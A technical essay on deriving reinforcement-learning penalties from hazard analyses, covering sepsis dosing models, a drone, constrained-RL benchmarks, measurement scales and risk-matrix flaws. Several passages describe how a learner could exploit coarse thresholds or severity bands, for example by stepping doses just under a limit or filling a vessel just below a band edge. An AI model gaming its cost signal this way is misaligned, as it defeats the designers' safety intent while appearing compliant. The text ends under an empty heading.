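One of the best documented cases of a hazard analysis leading to a penalty is in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's harmful response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they don't know the best doses. In 2017 Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning model on American hospital records to recommend doses of both. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues adapted this model and analysed its hazards much as engineers would analyse those of an industrial plant.

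Their team consisted of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers. They first described how a hospital would use the model. A doctor proposes a dose, checks the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. A nurse then gives the drug. Next, the team applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP that follows the flow of information instead of chemicals, with the guide words omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For example, they used "omission" to identify the hazard "no vasopressor administered". They skipped "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment is better.

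Under "Incorrect," the team identified three hazards: the wrong drug, a wrong dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. They focused on the sudden change. The body clears half of a common vasopressor within seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

The team's worksheet entry for this hazard lists 19 possible causes, including a kinked line and a nurse's arithmetic error, and gives a severity rating of "major/considerable" but no likelihood rating. Five of the causes lie in the model itself, and the team wrote a requirement for each. R3, which concerns penalties, states that "An appropriate cost function shall be defined to penalise hazardous behaviours". R0, the general requirement above these five, is that sudden changes in the recommended dose should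 be close to clinicians' practice.

The "cost function" in R3 is the training loss, which is a different thing from the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. The model is a neural network that estimates the future reward from giving each dose to a patient in a given state, and it recommends the dose with the highest estimate. The training loss measures how far the estimates are off, and training changes the network to reduce it. Jia and colleagues added a term to this loss:

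λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The change is the recommended dose minus the previous one, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ₂ is a weight that the designers tune. The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows for larger changes. The designers also added the change in dose relative to the previous one as an input to the model.

They compared the policies on the records of 2,160 patients whom the model had not seen in training, counting how many would have had at least one jump above 0.75 under each policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), the first report on the same model, also gives the share of the time that each policy prescribed vasopressors and an estimate of its reward. The two papers give slightly different counts for the clinicians.

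| Policy | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 or 60 (about 3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The original model made sudden jumps in an alarming 35% of patients, and probably no one would have looked for them without the hazard analysis. The modified model cut the number of patients with a jump by 77.5%, and the team considers R0 satisfied. That is generous, because the modified model still makes sudden jumps in almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did. It also lost about three quarters of the original model's estimated advantage over the clinicians. Part of the drop in jumps may be because it prescribes vasopressors less often, which leaves fewer occasions for a jump.

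It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the team introduced it together with the new input and neither paper reports testing either one alone. The new input alone might explain much of the improvement, since a model can hardly avoid large changes without a direct measure of them.

Another reason to doubt the penalty is that, as printed, it gives training no direction in which to adjust the network. Training makes very small adjustments, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The penalty depends on which dose has the highest estimate, and a very small adjustment almost never changes that. The team's code may handle this in a way the formula omits, but only a separate test could show whether it does.

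The threshold also misses some large increases. The model chooses among five levels of vasopressor, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the lowest level to the highest is 0.786, which is over the threshold. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted, although it would affect a patient in nearly the same way. A threshold is in effect a rating scale with two categories, and is just as coarse. A learner could avoid the penalty by giving the 0.04 dose before each increase to the highest level.

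The designers used the hazard analysis to decide what to penalise, but not how much. They based the threshold on the model's dose levels and on clinical literature in which doses above 0.5 count as high. They set the weight by tuning, without using the "major/considerable" rating, so the formula could have been the same if they had rated the hazard "minor".

The team also did not set a budget. The penalty discourages sudden jumps, but training never checks whether their rate has become acceptable. R0 comes close to providing a limit, however. The designers could have assigned a cost of 1 to each patient with a jump above 0.75 and set the budget at the clinicians' rate, about 0.03 per patient. The modified model's rate of 0.08 would then have clearly exceeded the budget, and a constrained algorithm would have kept increasing the penalty for jumps.

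### One penalty for four hazards

Researchers at York and Imperial College London later repeated the exercise on the AI Clinician, a better-known sepsis model that Imperial's group published in 2018. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four unsafe decisions that a computer can recognise from a patient's record. The ideal dose for a patient is often unknown, so the team's clinicians picked extremes that would be unquestionably dangerous, as Festor and Komorowski explain in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). The table shows how often each situation arose in 984,269 recorded decision points and what the hospital's clinicians did.

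| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor at high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid for a patient who already has too much | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

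The designers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision, a number they found by trial and error to be large enough to change the policy. Because they applied the penalty per decision and let the frequencies come from the data, they avoided counting likelihood twice. However, using the same penalty for all four kinds of unsafe decision implies that leaving very low blood pressure untreated does as much harm as giving too much fluid, and the paper doesn't argue that it does. Festor and colleagues note that a designer could tune each penalty separately.

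Retraining reduced unsafe decisions modestly. The clinicians made 21,489, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained one would have made 18,929. That is 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, on a scale where the clinicians' policy scored about 0. Some of that fall occurs simply because the new reward subtracts penalties that the old one did not.

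The clinicians' figures also raise doubts about whether the four conditions measure the hazards. Intensive care doctors probably did not make an unquestionably dangerous decision in more than half of all cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment. Some with bleeding around the brain may have needed high blood pressure. A penalty on the measured condition pushes the learner away from all of these decisions, including the right ones.

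### A drone that keeps its distance

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts system-theoretic process analysis to trained neural networks. The analysis normally examines a system's separate controllers, but a network trained on a whole task has no such parts. RL-STPA instead divides the task into phases, tests the trained network in each one, and uses the results to change the reward or the training conditions. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated drone that carries a package through a forest.

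The analysis begins with four losses to prevent: injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. It then names three hazards that could cause them. One is that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and the operating requirements make this measurable by setting a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, Senczyszyn and colleagues scored the drone with

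penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance) / 0.25,

where the distance comes from a laser sensor. The penalty is −2.5 at half the minimum separation and −5 on contact. It presumably applies only within the 0.25 metres, since farther out the formula would give the drone a bonus.

They then added wind. The drone got past a single tree in 100% of flights in still air and in a light breeze, 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9, and 40% at 18. Each test had 20 flights, so the gap between 55% and 40% is only three flights and could easily be chance, but the fall from 100% to either figure could not. The separation measure showed that even in still air, when every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the rules allowed. Senczyszyn and colleagues still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with their own requirement.

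They responded by adding training stages with increasing wind and a reward penalty for coming too close. The paper shows that this kind of analysis can find a measurable hazard, but it doesn't report how the retrained drone performed, so it provides no evidence that the new penalty made the drone safer.

The number 5 in the formula also has no connection to the four losses. A branch 10 centimetres away incurs the same penalty as another aircraft at that distance, although a collision with the aircraft could be far worse. Speed doesn't affect the penalty either. If a designer applied it at every time step, a drone that flew slowly past a tree would accumulate a larger total than one that passed at the permitted maximum of 15 metres per second, because it would spend longer inside the limit.

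### Zero-or-one costs and graded costs

The drone's penalty grows as the drone gets closer, while the proposed cost for a dose jump is either 0 or 1. The better form depends on whether the harm varies in degree. A relief valve either opens or stays shut, so a fixed cost per opening makes sense. A fixed cost also makes the budget easy to understand, since an average cost of 0.03 per patient means three patients in 100 had a jump. With a graded cost, the same average could come from many slight violations or a few serious ones.

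A fixed charge gives the learner bad incentives when a condition gets steadily more dangerous. Suppose an hour at 5 degrees above the reactor's temperature limit has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a runaway, and an hour at 10 degrees above has a one in 1,000 chance. If a runaway causes a $9 million loss, the charges should be $90 and $9,000. A zero-or-one cost charges both hours the same amount, so a controller that has already crossed the limit has no incentive to stay close to it.

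Making the charge proportional to the excess doesn't fix this. The hour at 10 degrees would then cost twice as much as the hour at 5, when it should cost 100 times as much. The controller would choose one hour at 10 degrees, with an expected loss of $9,000, over three hours at 5, with an expected loss of $270. A graded cost is an improvement only if it roughly follows the expected loss.

Benchmarks use both forms. Besides the graded costs described earlier, the tasks from Tomilin and colleagues include a speed limit with a fixed cost, which is the same whether a robot is slightly or far over the limit.

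A later sepsis experiment shows how badly a zero-or-one cost can perform. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) used a real constraint, a limit on total cost. The hand-written cost was 1 if the patient received more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours, plus 1 if the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. The paper compared it with a graded cost that a neural network learned by contrasting doctors' decisions with simulated unsafe ones.

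Without constraints, an earlier type of sepsis model changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 in 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for the physicians. Adding either cost reduced this share to zero. The policy with the hand-written cost achieved this by giving almost no vasopressor. Its highest dose was 0.00 in the main results and 0.0011 in a second analysis. With the learned cost, the highest dose was 0.11. Fang and colleagues rightly describe this as more appropriate, but typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2, so even this policy never exceeded the low end of that range.

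Fang and colleagues attribute the hand-written cost's poor performance partly to its uniform penalty, which is the same for 3,000 millilitres of fluid as for just over 2,000. That is a fair criticism, but it can't fully explain the result. A vasopressor dose of 0.1 is far below the threshold and incurs no penalty, so the constraint gave the learner no reason to avoid it. The training method may have been at fault. Unlike the hand-written cost, the learned cost also takes account of the patient's history, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of grading the penalty.

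They also tried cost functions written by language models, and judged each policy by survival among the patients whose actual treatment was closest to its recommendations. The language models' costs gave better results than no cost with one training algorithm, but with another, both they and the hand-written cost gave worse results than no cost.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) studies the form of the cost in Safety Gym's navigation tasks. It begins with two standard algorithms that kept violating the constraints when the budget was zero, although their average cost settled at 0.5 when the budget was 0.5. One adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and the other, constrained policy optimisation, limits each change to the policy so that the predicted cost stays within budget. Setting the budget below zero made constrained policy optimisation safe but much worse at its task, and made no difference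 to the Lagrangian algorithm.

Next, the robot incurred a cost for every step that brought it closer to the nearest hazard, in proportion to the distance it covered. With this cost, constrained policy optimisation soon stopped violating the constraints, but its reward collapsed. The multiplier method came close to zero violations and still did its task well. When any step towards a hazard, however small, instead had a fixed cost of 1, both algorithms were safe or nearly safe but did their task very badly. The results depended on both the grading of the cost and the algorithm, so a cost function that works with one method may fail with another.

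He and colleagues are only partly right to attribute the original failures to zero-or-one costs. In the task on which they developed their method, the original cost already grew as the robot went deeper into a hazard. It lacked a precursor cost, which applies outside the hazard, before a violation begins.

They searched for an extra cost automatically. They generated 50 small neural networks, each of which computed a cost from the robot's sensor readings, and trained robots with each one. They kept the networks that led to the fewest violations and varied those to produce the next 50. The best network assigned a cost to being right beside a hazard. Adding this to the original cost eliminated violations in several tasks but lowered the reward somewhat. A simpler cost that treated each hazard as three times its real size also eliminated violations, but with a much lower reward.

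He and colleagues judged every candidate in the search by the original cost alone, leaving out the extra cost, so a robot could not appear safer just because a new formula gave it a lower cost. An engineer with a hazard assessment can do the same by using whatever penalties on accident precursors help the controller learn, then judging the finished controller by the loss from the accidents themselves.

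## Coarse categories and the numbers put on them

To judge a controller by the loss from its accidents, a designer has to know that loss, but many assessments give only a severity category. Using the category number as the cost signal, so that a severity-2 event counts as 2 and a severity-4 event as 4, assumes a size for the step from one category to the next, which the ratings do not give. Researchers in other fields also convert ratings to numbers this way. Sönning (2024), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, describes a review of 4,441 linguistics publications, in which the vast majority of researchers with rating-scale data converted the ratings to numbers, almost always equally spaced whole numbers.

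### Four kinds of scale

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and had not agreed. Stevens replied that their disagreement was really about what measurement means. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then distinguished four kinds of scale by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

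| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any swap of labels | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Sizes of differences as well | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios as well, from a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

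This gives a test for any claim made with numbers, which is whether the claim is still true after a permitted change. A claim that is true with one permitted set of numbers and false with another depends on a choice of labels and gives no information about the world. For example, the claim that one temperature is twice another holds for 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, but fails in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Measurement theorists call a claim meaningful if it passes the test. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) explain and then criticise this usage in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

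### Same ranks, different numbers

Severity categories are ordinal, so a severity-4 event is worse than a severity-2 event by an unspecified amount. Suppose policy P causes three severity-2 events a year and policy Q causes one severity-4 event. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several sets of numbers that can stand for the same five ranks. The first four rows below use his sets, and the last gives each category ten times the value of the one before.

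| Numbers for categories 1 to 5 | Yearly cost of P | Yearly cost of Q | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 4 | Q |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −3 | 1 | P |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6 | 8 | P |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 30 | 1,000 | P |

Every row respects the ranks, but the rows disagree on whether Q costs less than P, so that claim fails the test. The choice of numbers still determines what the agent learns. With the first set and a budget of 5, the agent may adopt Q but not P, while with the last set and a budget of 100, it may adopt P but not Q. The set centred on zero is worse still, because each minor event lowers the agent's total cost and so lets it offset severe ones.

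Some comparisons stay the same however the designer renumbers the severity levels. If policy R causes one severity-4 event and one severity-2 event, it costs more than Q under any positive numbers. More generally, one policy costs at least as much as another under every increasing set of positive numbers exactly when it causes at least as many events at or above each severity level. P and Q don't meet this condition, because P causes more events of severity 2 or worse, while Q causes more of severity 4 or worse. Many real safety decisions are like this, since a precaution against a rare disaster often causes more small losses, such as batches the operator dumps early.

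*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, a commentary on measurement, discusses a similar reversal between two groups of ratings, one with identical scores and the other with widely varying scores. It notes that the original order would more likely have survived relabelling if the two groups had been similarly spread out. This offers little reassurance when comparing a controller that has frequent small accidents with one that has rare large ones, because their scores are likely to be spread differently.

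The designer also has to check whether a higher score means a worse or a better outcome. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel's study of 30 petroleum industry papers that used risk matrices. Five of the 30 gave lower scores to worse outcomes, as the American military standard does. A designer who copied those scores into a cost function would penalise the learner least for the worst accidents.

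The category descriptions alone make it hard to defend treating the steps on a scale as equal. Krisper notes that the ten-point severity scale in failure mode and effects analysis runs from annoyances, through the loss of secondary and then primary functions, to failures of safety. The step from a rattle to a broken radio is unlikely to match the step from a stalled engine to failed brakes. A US Army example scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, and weights them 0.4 and 0.6. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found no stated reason for these numbers. In the Army's table, an almost certain event with negligible consequences scores 2.6, the same as an unlikely event with serious ones.

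The labels influence people too, even people who know what the categories mean. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, asked 1,273 members of the British public to compare flood risks. They randomly assigned participants to categories labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. They told everyone that each category stood for five times the one below, an explanation that a learning algorithm given only the labels lacks. On average, the first group answered 7.61 of 18 comparison questions correctly and the second answered 10.39. The second group still did better when Sutherland and colleagues excluded the questions it could answer by reading a ratio off the axis.

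### Why costs need a true zero

Engineers could conceivably establish that the steps between their categories are equal, which would give them an interval scale, but that still wouldn't justify adding up the labels. Suppose one controller causes one severity-5 event a year and another causes two severity-2 events. With the labels 1 to 5, their yearly totals are 5 and 4. On an interval scale the designer may add 10 to every label, since the differences between categories stay the same, but the totals then become 15 and 24, which reverses their order. The extra 10 counts once for each event, so it penalises having more events, however mild. It leaves the difference between two policies' totals unchanged only if they cause the same number of events.

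Zero on the cost scale means that no event occurred. A year without accidents has zero accident loss in any currency, so the designer has to measure the cost of every event from that point. Adding a constant to the events alone changes how much worse an accident is than no accident, which is the comparison a cost function is meant to express. Adding a constant to every training step, including safe ones, has a different effect. If all episodes had the same length, each policy's total would rise by the same amount, and the designer could raise the budget to match. If the agent could end an episode early, however, a positive cost on safe steps would give it a reason to do so.

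Values on a ratio scale can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a positive constant. Doing this to the costs leaves the constrained problem unchanged, provided the designer rescales the budget too, as the change from dollars to thousands of dollars showed. The learner therefore faces the same problem in any units when costs are on a ratio scale, but the problem depends on the labels when the scale is ordinal or interval.

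### Range compression

Putting a hazard in a category also discards whatever the engineers knew about where it falls within that category, so very different risks can receive the same rating. This is known as range compression. In the batch reactor, the cell for severity band 4 and likelihood band 2 covers losses from $1 million to $10 million and frequencies from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. Each range spans a factor of ten, so expected losses within the cell span a factor of 100, from $1,000 to $100,000 a year.

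The runaway reaction and the relief discharge lie near those two corners, so their expected losses differ by a factor of 67 although they share a cell. How much of that difference reaches the learner depends on how the designer defines the cost. If each hazard adds its risk score to the yearly cost, the two hazards count equally and the factor of 67 is lost. If the designer instead assigns each event a cost by severity band and lets the simulator supply the frequencies, only the difference in severity within the band is lost, which is a factor of about 8 ($9 million against $1.1 million). Replacing the band's label with a typical dollar figure wouldn't restore that difference, because both events would get the same figure.

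The top category usually has no upper limit, so the compression there can be far larger. JPT gives the example of a matrix whose highest category starts at $20 million. It would group a loss of that size with one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Under the American military standard, an accident is catastrophic whether it kills one person or fifty. A learner with a fixed penalty for that category would choose one accident with fifty deaths over two accidents with one death each.

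Narrower bands reduce the compression. The British government's National Risk Register, which Sutherland and colleagues took as their model, uses likelihood categories that each cover a factor of five. But narrower bands help only if the estimates are precise enough to choose between them, and the teams at the ammonia site disagreed by far more than a factor of ten. When estimates differ that much, a wide band may accurately reflect what is known.

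But a designer can't tell from the band whether this is so. Krisper points out that a category replaces the engineers' uncertainty with its own range. One team may be confident that a loss would be between $1 million and $1.2 million, another may be able to say only that it would be between $50,000 and $20 million, and both may write "4". A designer who can still reach the team should ask for the estimate they had before they chose the band.

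### What a learner does inside a category and at its edge

Engineers normally rate a hazard and move on, but a learner keeps adjusting its behaviour to the cost throughout training, so the category boundaries can influence what it does. For example, a seal leak might cost $100,000 for every tonne in the vessel, with the cost function placing each leak in a severity band according to its loss. The assessed loss of $110,000 would then correspond to a batch of 1.1 tonnes. Larger batches earn more reward, but the cost stays at 3 until the loss reaches $1 million, so the controller will tend to fill the vessel to just under ten tonnes.

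At 9.9 tonnes, a leak costs $990,000. If leaks still happen 0.11 times a year, the expected loss rises from $12,100 to $108,900 a year, but the learner's cost signal stays the same. The amount would vary from batch to batch, so the controller would probably keep a small margin below ten tonnes. The size of that margin would depend on how precisely the controller could fill the tank, and hardly at all on how bad a nine-tonne leak is.

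The incentive is far too strong at the boundary between bands. Cutting a batch from 10.1 tonnes to 9.9 reduces the loss from a leak by $20,000, or 2%, and moves it from band 4 to band 3. Cutting a batch from 9 tonnes to 2 reduces the loss by $700,000 and leaves the band unchanged. A learner that can make only one of these cuts will make the first, though the second is worth 35 times as much to the owner. Better-spaced numbers make this worse. The small cut lowers the charge from 4 to 3 if the charges are the labels 1 to 5, but from 1,000 to 100 if each band's charge is ten times the last.

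Fixing one charge for all seal leaks, because the worksheet put them in band 3, removes the boundary, but the charge then does not vary with the loss. The controller could fill the vessel to 50 tonnes, for a loss of $5 million per leak, and receive the same charge as for 1.1 tonnes. If the simulator can calculate the loss from each leak, charging that loss avoids both problems. The sepsis model's dose threshold was the same kind of boundary.

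People also respond to boundaries. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the flood experiment, participants in its studies tended to favour actions that moved a risk across a colour boundary in the matrix. This bias was most common among those who were best with numbers.

Companies can also have a financial reason to care where the boundaries between categories fall. Krisper's example is ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. A situation that most drivers meet "a few times" a year belongs in one exposure class, and one that the average driver meets once a month or more belongs in the next class up. The standard's informative examples leave it unclear where something that happens six times a year should go. Krisper says that moving a borderline case down a class can lower the required safety level from D to C and halve the development effort. He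 doesn't show that companies choose the lower class for this reason, but a designer who inherits a borderline rating would do well to ask how the team settled it.

The category boundaries are largely a matter of convention. JPT reports that many practitioners use the ranges in their company's documents. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel varied the width of the categories with a single multiplier and found that a small change could greatly alter the priority order. Moving a boundary also changes the point at which a learned controller stops filling the vessel.

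### How people choose the categories

People also use the categories unevenly. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post about the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard's work, reports his finding that 75% of responses on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4. If so, most hazards in an assessment would have nearly the same label. A charge of 4 is only a third larger than a charge of 3, but losses in those two bands of the reactor's severity scale range from $100,000 to $10 million, a factor of 100.

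Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, used Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on how people misjudge probability and value to predict biases in risk matrices, then tested for them statistically in matrices from industry. They found that likelihood ratings clustered towards the middle and that consequence ratings were systematically too high.

Clustering alone doesn't prove bias. Teams tend to leave trivial hazards off the list and to deal with intolerable ones before they finish it, so the hazards that remain may really be middling. This could account for some of the clustering in both Hubbard's figures and those of Smith and colleagues.

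The two biases would also affect a cost function differently. If every consequence rating were one category too high and each category's charge were ten times the last, every charge would be ten times too large. The charges would keep the right proportions and would be wrong only relative to a budget set independently in real money. (The exception is a hazard already in the top category, which can't be rated any higher, so its charge would be too low relative to the others.) Crowded likelihood ratings do change the proportions, because they make rare hazards look more common and common ones look rarer. This matters if the designer uses the ratings to set the charge for a precursor, but not if the designer charges only for the loss per event.

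Rare events are also difficult to rate. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities from 0 to about 0.05 as zero and those from about 0.92 to 0.99 as certain. The runaway reaction and the relief discharge, at 0.009 and 0.0011 a year, both fall in the lower range, so a team that relies on intuition may struggle to tell them apart, even though the runaway reaction is about eight times as frequent.

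When the likelihood bands are words, the reader of the worksheet may not understand what its writer meant. The post on Hubbard's work cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people can differ hugely in how they understand verbal descriptions, even after being given specific guidelines on what the terms mean. A glossary at the front of the assessment is useful, but a designer can't assume that the team followed it when rating.

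### Is the rule against arithmetic too strict?

Many statisticians think Stevens was wrong to restrict what people may calculate from ordinal data. Velleman and Wilkinson collect their objections. In a 1953 parody, Frederic Lord imagined a professor accused of selling unusually low football numbers to the freshman team. A statistician averages the numbers to test the accusation, although they are only names, because the freshmen want to know whether their numbers are low. John Tukey argued that all knowledge rests on approximation, so an imperfect scale is no reason to throw information away. Others concluded from simulations that, for typical data, it makes no difference whether a scale is ordinal or interval. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal ratings often "leads to fruitful results".

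He added that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. An attitude survey with five answers may have nearly equal steps, but the reactor's severity scale doesn't, because its second band is $90,000 wide and its fourth is $9 million wide. The engineers made the steps unequal so that a few categories could cover everything from a spill to an explosion.

Velleman and Wilkinson defend forbidden calculations mainly by pointing out that scientists have used them to reach results that held up and helped with decisions. But a scientist who averages ratings can check the conclusion against new data and drop it if it fails. A learner searches for low-cost policies, so it is likely to find the ones whose harm the labels understate. Severe accidents are also too rare for anyone to correct the labels quickly from experience.

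Louis Guttman's version of the objection is the most relevant here. "Permission is not required in data analysis," he wrote in 1977. An analyst needs a loss function, a rule for how bad each possible error is, and it may treat ordered categories as numbers if that suits the problem. In statistics, the ratings are the data and the analyst chooses the loss function separately, but a designer in constrained learning who uses category numbers as costs has made the ratings into the loss function. By Guttman's argument, the designer therefore still needs a rule for how bad each outcome is, which the ratings don't provide. Wall uses decision theory to reach much the same conclusion, that a matrix records what an outcome would be and how likely it is, but the decision-maker still has to say how much they want to avoid it.

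The critics are right that the type of a scale depends on what else one knows. Velleman and Wilkinson describe a raffle in which ticket 126 won. The number was only a label for deciding who had won, but because the organisers had handed out tickets in order from 1, a guest could also use it to estimate attendance. Similarly, "severity 4" is only a rank until someone looks up the band limits, and then it means a loss between $1 million and $10 million. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and bands with dollar limits seem a good example of a scale between the two.

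The limits are enough to compare P with Q. Three severity-2 events cost between $30,000 and $300,000 in total, and one severity-4 event costs at least $1 million, so Q is worse on the reactor's scale and the labels 1 to 5 give the wrong answer. Fewer than ten severity-2 events always cost less than one severity-4 event, and more than 1,000 always cost more. For 10 to 1,000 events, the comparison depends on where in their bands the losses fall. If the assessment defines its bands only in words, even the comparison of P with Q remains undecided until someone who knows the plant estimates the losses.

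## Ranking reversals in risk matrices

A severity band with dollar limits is enough to compare some accidents, but a risk matrix that combines severity with likelihood can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority. Critics call this a ranking reversal. The batch reactor's seal leak and foam-over are an example.

Cox gives a starker example, which Krisper retells with the matrix from MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category. But the first gets a medium rating because a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, while the second gets a high rating because a ten-pound spill counts as marginal or even critical.

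The ratings go wrong because the highest frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one a week. Soil at some sites may cope with an ounce of fuel at a time but not with ten pounds at once, which could justify the ratings there, but the matrix gives the same ratings wherever the fuel goes.

Krisper gives an example of the opposite reversal, in which the matrix underrates the more severe risk. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a product of 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, for a product of 4. The car leaks 26 litres a year (Krisper says about 100) and the plane leaks 200, nearly eight times as much. In Cox's example, the matrix underrates the more frequent risk, so giving one axis more weight can't fix both reversals.

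### Cox's three conditions

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to avoid at least the worst errors. His argument measures severity and likelihood from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, explains the three conditions he proposed for a matrix whose cells are green, yellow or red:

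- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell is a larger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if severity and likelihood rise together, a hazard can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards of equal risk have the same colour, as far as possible. A cell is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. The rule for red is the mirror image, and cells that overlap with both are yellow.

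The proof depends on the cells having vertical and horizontal edges. On a chart with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, all hazards of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. These curves therefore cut across the cells.

A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose each axis has three equal bands, the centre cell is green and the cell to its right is red. A hazard with a severity and likelihood of 0.66 is in the green cell and has a risk of 0.44, while one with a severity of 0.68 and a likelihood of 0.34 is in the red cell and has a risk of only 0.23. This reversal can happen across any edge shared by a red and a green cell.

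A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left column. The bottom row includes likelihoods arbitrarily close to zero, so a hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.001 has a risk of 0.0009. The green cell in the bottom left corner contains far larger risks, such as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the conditions leave only one possible colouring:

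| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom right cell contains risks of at most 0.33, while the red cell starts at 0.44. They share no risk level, so consistent colouring requires the bottom right cell to be green. The cell above it can't be red because it touches a green cell, but it contains risks as large as 0.67, so it is yellow. Betweenness requires the centre cell to be yellow too, because if it were green, a hazard moving up the diagonal would go straight from green to red.

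Cox's theorem extends this to larger matrices. The left column and bottom row are always green, and the second column and second row are never red. A four-by-four matrix again has only one permitted colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner. According to Krisper, a five-by-five matrix has two permitted colourings.

The matrix from MIL-STD-882C fails the betweenness condition. It rates a hazard with remote likelihood and marginal severity as low, but rates a hazard one category higher on both axes, with occasional likelihood and critical severity, as high. The two cells meet at a corner, so a team whose estimates are near it could move a hazard from the lowest priority to the highest by revising both estimates slightly.

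A matrix that meets all three conditions can still reverse rankings. In the four-by-four version, a 24% chance of the worst possible loss is green, with a risk of 0.24, while a 26% chance of a loss about a quarter as bad is yellow, with a risk of about 0.07. The conditions prevent reversals only between red and green hazards. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, such pairs make up 12% of all pairs in the three-by-three version and 22% in the four-by-four. Cox estimates that fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs can be compared correctly and unambiguously with a typical matrix.

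### Worse than tossing a coin

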